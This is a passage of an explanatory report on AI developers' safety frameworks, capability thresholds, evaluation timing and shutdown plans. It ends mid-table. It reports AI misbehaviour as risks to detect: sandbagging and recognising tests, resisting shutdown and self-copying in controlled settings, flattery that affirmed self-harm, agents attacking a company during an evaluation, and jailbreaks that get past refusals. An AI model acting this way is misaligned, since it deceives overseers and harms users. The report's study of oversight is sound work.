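# AI developers' if-then plans and shutdown plans, and what sharing them with government achieves

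## What if-then plans and shutdown plans are

An if-then plan is a document in which an AI developer states in advance what it will do if one of its models becomes dangerous. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for that ability, and promises that if a model has it, the company will stop until certain protections are ready. A shutdown plan sets out who may restrict a model or take it offline, in what order, and what the company must show before it runs the model again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, published the first detailed if-then plans in 2023 and 2024. Governments first asked for such plans and now require parts of them by law.

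### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through a full example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The example is a model good enough to replace a human expert advising on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that supplied this expertise would put these weapons within reach of anyone with access to it.

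Karnofsky calls the level of ability at which the plan takes effect a tripwire; the more common term is capability threshold. A model reaches his threshold if it can interactively coach a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes this person as having a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He says there that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

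The ideal test would give the model to a group of such people, withhold it from a second group, and compare how many weapons each group made. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers could have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is informative but slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into questions for a real model. The cheapest method, and the usual one in 2024, is a set of chemistry and biology questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but passing doesn't establish that it would be. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when the results show that the threshold is near, without waiting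 for proof that the model has crossed it. A developer can do this by setting an alert level, which is a lower test result that starts the preparations.

His plan then requires two safeguards. First, even a determined user must reliably fail to get weapons advice from the model. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, use a second AI system to detect them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. A "red team" of testers then attacks these defences, and the developer considers them sufficient only if the team fails. This standard was hard to meet in 2024, because users could still bypass models' refusals with well-chosen prompts, which is known as jailbreaking.

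The second safeguard is against theft. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, usually using enormous amounts of data, until its outputs are useful. The finished numbers are the model weights, and running the model on them to answer a request is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Karnofsky therefore asks for storage secure enough that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

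A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release or even store the model until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because a company that finishes the training run is already storing the model's weights.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Karnofsky does not specify how destructive the weapon must be, but he cites Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Developers and legislators have set much lower thresholds.

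The definition with legal force comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted in September 2025. In the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

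- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form. The human threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries combined, but summaries of the law tend to omit the injuries. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths.

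The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) applied the term to much larger harms: thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. An AI-run cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe in California but fall far short of one under that policy. Two parties can therefore both promise to prevent "catastrophic risk" and mean quite different events.

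Karnofsky thinks if-then plans suit dangers that arrive as a few discrete disasters, which is why the requirement of a single incident matters. He thinks harms that build up through many small events may be better handled by noticing them and reacting.

### Danger before release

A model can pose risks before it is released. Companies use their models themselves, often before the public can, which is called internal deployment. Under California's SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or testing it. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers internal deployment, along with the development and storage of a model.

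Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2023 between deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Pausing release does not address containment risks such as theft of the weights or a model escaping during internal use.

How a model is released also limits what a shutdown plan can do, because the plan reaches only the copies that somebody still controls. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) made this point about published weights when it recommended that developers try small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.

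### Three documents that are easy to confuse

A **safety framework** sets out what a developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. It contains the thresholds, the tests and the required safeguards, and most of Karnofsky's example would belong in it. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California calls this kind of document a "frontier AI framework".

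A **shutdown plan** is the procedure for stopping a model's training or use. A framework may commit a company to pausing but leave open who gives the order outside working hours, or what happens to a hospital that relies on the model. The UK government advised developers to prepare to pause training runs and reduce access to released models, warn customers that access might be reduced, and make contingency plans to limit disruption. A safety framework can include parts of this procedure. Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic found during training that a model had already passed the next danger level, it would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to decide whether to delete the weights. A full shutdown plan would set out steps like these for both released and internal models, each with a restart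 condition, meaning what the company must show before using the model again.

An **incident report** describes something that has already happened. The UK government suggested including the dates and location, the models involved, the people affected, the harm done, and how the developer might have avoided it. California asks for a shorter report with the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it was associated with internal use.

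Laws require developers to report particular events. California calls these critical safety incidents and lists four: a breach or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; a loss of control that kills or injures someone; and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reaching a capability threshold is not on the list. A government that relied on incident reports alone could therefore not learn that a model was able to help someone make a weapon until somebody had been hurt. The UK government proposed a separate notice for this case. The developer would tell the authorities when a model met a threshold and which safeguards it intended to add, and would notify them again before release.

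### From company policy to law

Anthropic published its policy on September 19, 2023, and says it was the first major AI company to publish one. It credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The central promise, which Anthropic has since changed, was to pause developing more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind.

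The British government was then preparing the first international summit on AI safety, for November 2023, and asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* set out the company's policy under a heading the government had proposed and repeated the promise to pause. This was an early case of a developer explaining its plan at a government's request, though the government could not require it and described its guidance as a menu of options. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own.

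At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. They came from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and also included South Korea's Naver and Samsung. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, commits them to setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining what they will do if a model meets them. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)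 records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

All of this was voluntary, and Karnofsky did not expect promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He regarded the plans as prototypes. He expected companies to find out which tests and safeguards were workable, and standards bodies and auditors to build on the results. He thought legislators might be ready to act in about two years. California acted sooner with SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, though the developers still choose the thresholds. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify.

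### How sharing a plan is supposed to lower risk

Advocates of if-then plans, and the governments that ask for them, rely on four mechanisms.

Having to show somebody a plan makes a developer prepare, because it must first work the plan out. If a company expects its models to reach the weapons threshold in two years, it can work out when it must hire people to work on jailbreaks and security. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as reporting that several of its teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next safety level. Preparation is also financial, and in its 2023 policy Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

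Outsiders who can read a plan may also find gaps that its writers missed or chose to leave. When Karnofsky compared the three published frameworks in 2024, he found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tied particular safeguards to particular thresholds, while Google DeepMind would choose safeguards case by case and said it intended to tie them to thresholds later. This kind of scrutiny requires a specific plan. The UK government recommended defining thresholds by observations clear enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

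Publishing a promise should also make it harder to drop. A company can abandon an internal rule without anyone outside noticing, but once the rule is public, employees, customers and journalists can compare the old version with the new. Companies can still change their rules, but the Seoul signatories agreed to announce changes in their approach and give reasons, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks.

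The fourth mechanism is that a government can prepare. A public document may not be enough for this, because a full account of how testers drew dangerous knowledge out of a model would help an attacker as much as an official. The Seoul signatories therefore agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, including the government of the country where each is headquartered, than they would publish. California's legislators gave a similar reason for incident reporting, which they expected to help the state respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. Karnofsky notes in his example that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Officials who learned that a model was nearing the threshold could start on those controls before anyone released it.

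## How the trigger is set and detected

An if-then plan takes effect only if somebody notices in time to act that a model has reached the threshold. That depends on how the developer chose the threshold and on how well and how often it tests its models.

### From a feared harm to a capability

Developers begin with threat modelling, a practice from cybersecurity in which analysts describe who might cause harm, what those people want and how they would do it. For an AI model, the analysts also ask what the model would add. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places the capability threshold at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its policy director, Painter, writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then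 Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that companies often ask whether a test measures this kind of increase in ability to cause harm or only shows that a model can do what a Google search already made possible.

The early company frameworks gave little explanation for their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He looked for abilities with a plausible route to harm and either a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Even the lower figure is ten times the property damage in California's definition. The abilities also had to be testable, might appear fairly soon, and would require difficult safeguards. A developer doesn't need an elaborate commitment for a cheap, quick safeguard, because it can adopt one as soon as the risk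 looks plausible.

These criteria exclude some real dangers. A model might be very useful for fraud, for example, but banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, which could limit the losses.

Six capabilities remained on Karnofsky's list. He paired each with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run for that capability and use to make decisions.

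| Capability | What the model could do | Hardest feasible test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Novices use the model to attempt safe laboratory work of similar difficulty |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise use the model to attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts |
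| General cyber operations | Raise a moderately resourced state programme to the technical level of the leading intelligence services | Cyber experts use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Vulnerability discovery | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software flaws and ways to exploit them | Security researchers work with the model, and testers measure how much faster they find flaws |
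| Persuasion | Dramatically increase the number of people persuaded per dollar spent | Persuasion experts build a campaign around the model and compare it with established methods |
| AI research and development | Do the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress in some other way | The model attempts tasks from researchers' daily work, while the developer watches for faster progress |

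Karnofsky called the list a sketch and expected further analysis to shorten or extend it. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### One capability worked through

Vulnerability discovery is a good example because the ability has something close to a natural unit, the number of serious flaws people find in a given time.

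The feared harm is a wave of cyberattacks that defenders cannot keep up with. Karnofsky used NotPetya as a reference point. This 2017 ransomware attack relied largely on two exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws) and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. He thought that if a model made exploits of that quality far more common, annual damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars, at least until defenders caught up. He considered this case weaker than the one for biological weapons because software companies could use the same model to find and fix their own flaws.

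The capability that follows from this harm is the narrow one of finding valuable software flaws faster than companies can repair them. An attacker also needs to choose targets, avoid detection and move through a network, but a model could be dangerous without doing any of that.

The threshold lies well beyond what human experts can do, so the test cannot just compare the model with an expert. Karnofsky suggests giving vulnerability researchers early access to the model, teaching them to use it well, and measuring whether they find and exploit flaws much faster. This is slow, so a developer would normally begin with a quicker test, such as asking the model to find known flaws in small programs. The quicker test is useful only if a model that fails it would also fail the slower one.

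Karnofsky suggests that if the model does speed up the researchers dramatically, the developer should study whether it helps attackers or defenders more before releasing it widely or building a stronger one. Depending on what the developer finds, it might need protections against misuse and theft that could withstand a state-backed group.

This plan can't work until "dramatically" is defined by a number. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, rather than debate it after they see the results. By then, a company with a model ready for release has an obvious reason to set the threshold higher. The choice of threshold already matters for software flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, records that new models abruptly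 increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent.

### Getting a true measurement

The Google DeepMind paper describes four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, open questions that a person marks, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, and trials that measure how much the model helps people with a difficult task. Of the four, the trials with people most closely resemble the real danger.

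Testers also have to draw out the best performance that a determined user could get from the model, which researchers call elicitation. The same paper cites Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. A developer that skipped elicitation would have badly underestimated the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

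*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers to give testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and to let them add tools or retrain it. This is especially important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since anyone could then retrain it. This work has no natural stopping point, because a tester can always find another way to improve the model's score. The Google DeepMind paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

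### Why the alert level must be lower than the threshold

A developer can't test its models continuously, and it keeps improving them between rounds of tests. After each round, it also needs time to interpret the results and choose a response. If it waits for a test to show that a model has reached the threshold, the model may have passed it months earlier. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reached a threshold.

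How low the alert level must be depends on how quickly the ability grows. If it doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

**alert level = threshold × 2^(−(time between tests + time to decide) / doubling time)**

Suppose a developer tests every six months, takes one month to decide, and expects the ability to double every four months. Seven months is 1.75 doubling times, so the ability can grow about 3.4-fold (2^1.75) before the developer acts. The alert level must therefore be about 30 percent of the threshold. If the threshold for vulnerability discovery were a tenfold speed-up, the developer would have to start preparing at about a threefold speed-up.

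The calculation covers the worst case, in which a model falls just short of the alert level on the day of a test, so nobody reacts for six months. By the next test, the model is at about 84 percent of the threshold, and it reaches the threshold a month later, as the developer makes its decision. The formula leaves out the time needed to build the safeguards. If that took three months, the total would rise from seven months to ten, and the alert level would have to fall to about 18 percent of the threshold.

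In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. With the other figures in the example unchanged, that would lower the necessary alert level from 50 percent of the threshold to 30 percent. If the doubling time also fell to two months, the alert level would have to be about 9 percent. The effect of faster doubling is one reason to treat automated AI research as a threshold in its own right. Painter argues that once models can do the research that improves them, it becomes hard to put any limit on the rate of progress, and therefore hard to rule out the other dangers.

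The formula works only if testers can measure the ability on one scale and the ability grows steadily, and neither is a safe assumption. A model that triples its score on a chemistry quiz has not become three times as dangerous, and vulnerability discovery rose suddenly in 2026. Better elicitation can also produce a jump overnight, without any new training, and the twentyfold improvement from Glazunov and Brand's work would far exceed a margin of 3.4. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin, but the company admitted a year later that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

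Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, keep the single scale but allow for imperfect tests. Call the threshold y*, the model's true level of danger y, and the sensitivity of the tests at any level u r(u). The chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold is then:

**P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y**

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests over the range between the threshold and the model's actual level. At the moment of crossing, that range has no width and the chance of a miss is 100 percent, so tests aimed at the threshold always detect the crossing late. The delay depends on how sensitive the tests are. For illustration, if the model is one unit past the threshold, a sensitivity of 2 per unit leaves a 14 percent chance of missing the crossing, while a sensitivity of 0.2 leaves an 82 percent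 chance. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to the level that current models seem to have reached.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses such a margin. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually means adding safeguards, but Google may instead adjust the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version only 10 percent for the frequency of its tests. It objected that Google never defined its "safety buffer", and that repeat testing depended on Google noticing a jump in ability, which might by then be too large for its safeguards. The 2026 version still gives no figure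 for the buffer where it describes the assessment, but Google checks versions of a model for such jumps when a round of later-stage training ends.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about a hypothetical government-led project, recommends a significant gap between the AI abilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. A government could use the same idea to decide when it wants to hear from a developer.

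### Proving danger and failing to rule it out

A plan can require safeguards either when tests show that a model is dangerous or when they no longer show that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision for a weak model that fails every test and for a model that has demonstrably helped a novice through the work of making a weapon. They lead to different decisions for models in between, including the leading models since about 2025.

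The difference arises because failing an easy test is reassuring but passing one proves little, as with the chemistry and biology questions in Karnofsky's first example. Safety researchers call this kind of reassurance an inability argument. Painter says the proper procedure is to give a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, which puts an upper limit on its ability. If the model passes every task, the developer can no longer use this argument for safety, but it also hasn't shown that the model is dangerous.

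Anthropic described this position in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

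The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to stay under the lower safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. On that basis, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that month, without having determined that the model needed them. Under a rule that required proof of danger, a developer would have kept releasing models with the old safeguards while it waited for better trials. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, several other developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks.

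The case for this rule is that a company can relax an unnecessary safeguard if better evidence arrives, but nobody can undo the harm if a missing safeguard allows someone to make a weapon. An unnecessary safeguard still costs money and sometimes blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own filters. The case is weaker when the response is a long pause, because mistaken caution then does much more harm.

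The rule also makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it do so, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". An official who is told that a danger "cannot be ruled out" learns that the developer is worried, but not how likely the danger is. The notice also becomes less informative if the developer cannot rule out the danger for any new model, because the trigger then no longer distinguishes a model just outside the safe range from one far beyond it. Developers have to rely on judgement instead, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

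### Where detection fails

**Tests can become too easy.** METR wrote RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that would each take researchers from leading laboratories about eight hours. In early 2025 Painter reported that models already performed roughly as well as the humans did in their first two hours, and he expected that even tasks of that length might soon be too easy for models. METR also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A plan that relies on a model's inability to do something needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but this estimate gives only a lower limit. The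 tests also could not reliably show when a model had reached an alert level set above 16 hours.

**Some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly.** Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Claude 4.6 often said it was being evaluated. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Apollo concluded that its tests could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo's finding was about behaviour, but the same problem could undermine tests of ability. A model that deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would appear to be safely below the alert level. Testers can remove the cues that give a test away and retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities emerge. It isn't clear how well future models will recognise a carefully designed test.

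Threat modelling finds only the harms that somebody has imagined. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o model failed to identify excessive sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. None of Karnofsky's six capabilities would have covered this, and he names others that he left out, such as specialised biological design tools and automated research on robotics or surveillance. A model may also be able to do worse than anything testers find, and the *Singapore Consensus* concludes that no established method can give high confidence about what they have missed.

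### Triggers based on capability, behaviour and harm

Because capability tests fail in these ways, a developer may also want triggers that depend on what its models have done. Painter suggested in 2025 that developers might need to base some commitments on how people use a model or on incident reports.

A capability trigger leaves the most time to act. In the worked example, a model that just reaches the alert level on the day of a test is seven months from the threshold, while one that just missed it at the previous test is by now only one month away. The developer therefore has one to seven months before the model becomes dangerous by the developer's own definition, and possibly longer before anyone misuses it. However, the developer must act on a prediction that may be wrong.

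A behaviour trigger takes effect when a model does something dangerous or is already doing the kind of work the plan was written to address. For AI research, Google may use the second kind of evidence alongside its tests, by looking at how much its models are speeding up its own work. Google reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into such research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the models can achieve. This avoids the problem of tests that are too easy, but it gives little notice because the speed-up has already begun.

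How long a developer has to respond to a dangerous act depends on where it happens. Researchers have observed models resisting shutdown and copying themselves in controlled settings, which can leave months to respond. If a model with access to outside systems did the same, there might be only minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the usual defence as a sequence from dangerous behaviour to detection, containment and intervention, and notes that some harm may occur before any response is possible. A behaviour trigger is therefore much safer if the developer has already contained the model.

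A harm trigger gives the first victims no warning, but it rests on the strongest evidence and can catch dangers that no test looked for. It also works fairly well where harm begins small and people can adapt, as banks might to fraud. Monitoring can sometimes set it off earlier. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an analysis by Dai and colleagues of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, which found sharp increases in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. A developer watching for such signs could have investigated while the harm was still growing. An engineered pathogen would not start with a comparable period of small incidents, so for that kind of danger a developer has to rely on the capability trigger, despite its uncertainty.

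## What developers say they will do at a threshold

When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or can no longer rule it out, the developer's framework should specify what the developer does next. Responses range from more testing to a halt in training. Each usually costs the company more than the one before, and none addresses every danger.

### From more tests to a pause

The mildest response is to test the model further. In October 2024 Anthropic turned one of its thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter ones. Further testing can spare a company an expensive measure it doesn't need, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and people may keep using the model in the meantime.

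The next step is stronger security for the model weights, at a level that depends on who is expected to try to steal them. For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new one, it recommends roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Security against theft does not prevent misuse by ordinary customers, and it may not cover theft by a company's own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, arguing that weapon-makers were more likely to get round a model's refusals than to steal the model.

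A developer can also limit what people do with the model by having it refuse some requests, closing accounts, and using separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers. These limits stop casual misuse on the company's own servers, but they fail against anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak. Anthropic declines to guarantee that its defences will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

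In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to approved customers. This keeps it from most would-be attackers while letting users such as security researchers repair software with it. But approved customers often get a model with weaker safeguards, so a dishonest customer who passes the vetting could do more harm than an ordinary user. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Since 2024 it has relied on access controls and monitoring for such users, whereas a general release requires intensive red-teaming.

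If the developer withholds the model altogether, no customer can misuse it, but the company still has the weights and its staff may still use the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. No restriction on release would have prevented the attack. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

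The most severe of these responses is a pause in training, which stops the company from making a more dangerous model while it catches up on safeguards. Training has several stages, and a pause may cover only one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In November Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, for its next flagship model. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Neither kind of pause makes existing models safer or slows a competitor.

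Companies promise severe responses less often than mild ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve included limits on use or access, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere was the only company with neither condition. These counts include any document that contains such a condition, whether the promise is firm or vague.

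### Five frameworks compared

The table compares the frameworks of five leading developers. The entries for Anthropic describe the July 2026 version of its policy, and those for OpenAI describe its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The entries for Meta and xAI, and the halting condition for Google DeepMind, follow METR's December 2025 comparison and leave out any later revisions.

| Framework | Response at the threshold | Condition for halting |
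|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Keeps its current safeguards against weapons misuse, extends them to more kinds of request at the second weapons threshold, and publishes its assessment of the risk | Delays a model that can automate AI research, but only if Anthropic has a significant lead or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | At "High", adds safeguards before release and security during development; at "Critical", adds safeguards during development as well | Withholds a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; requires the same of a Critical model while it is still in development |
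| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | At the alert threshold, assesses how near the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan | Has conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Grades the risk as moderate, high or critical according to how far the model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Stops development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |
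| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Sets numerical thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Has conditions for halting release, but none for halting development |

OpenAI's two levels differ in the kind of danger as well as the response. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. For example, it could help a novice make a known biological threat. A Critical model creates a route with no ready precedent, such as by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

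In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. An official who reads only one of the two documents will therefore miss part of the plan.

Anthropic's policy is unusual in listing, for each threshold, both what the company itself plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For models that could help a well-resourced team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt the state-resistant security described above. For itself, it promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. Anthropic treats the industry recommendations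 as a goal and states that it cannot commit to following them alone.

### Who decides, and what difference a rival makes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

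At OpenAI, the chief executive or a chosen deputy makes the final decision on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further checks. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is not guaranteed. At both companies, the person who answers for commercial results also has a decisive say over safety.

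Both frameworks also take account of what competitors do. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that before making any adjustment it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

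Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company halts depends on its competitors. It promises to delay in two situations, and both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
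- **The competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest then. They also do not cover a model that crosses a weapons threshold but can't yet automate research. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. Officials can't plan around that freedom as they could around a promise to pause.

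Meta's framework can have a similar effect without mentioning competitors' conduct. It sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its model would not uniquely enable the scenario.

The argument for such clauses is that holding a model back achieves little if an attacker can already use an equivalent one. This is reasonable for a single decision, but across an industry, each company can cite the others' lower standards as a reason to lower its own, and everyone's safeguards may weaken without any company choosing that outcome. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to report when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

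### How firm the wording is

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives each company a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

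Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 51 percent, which is the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
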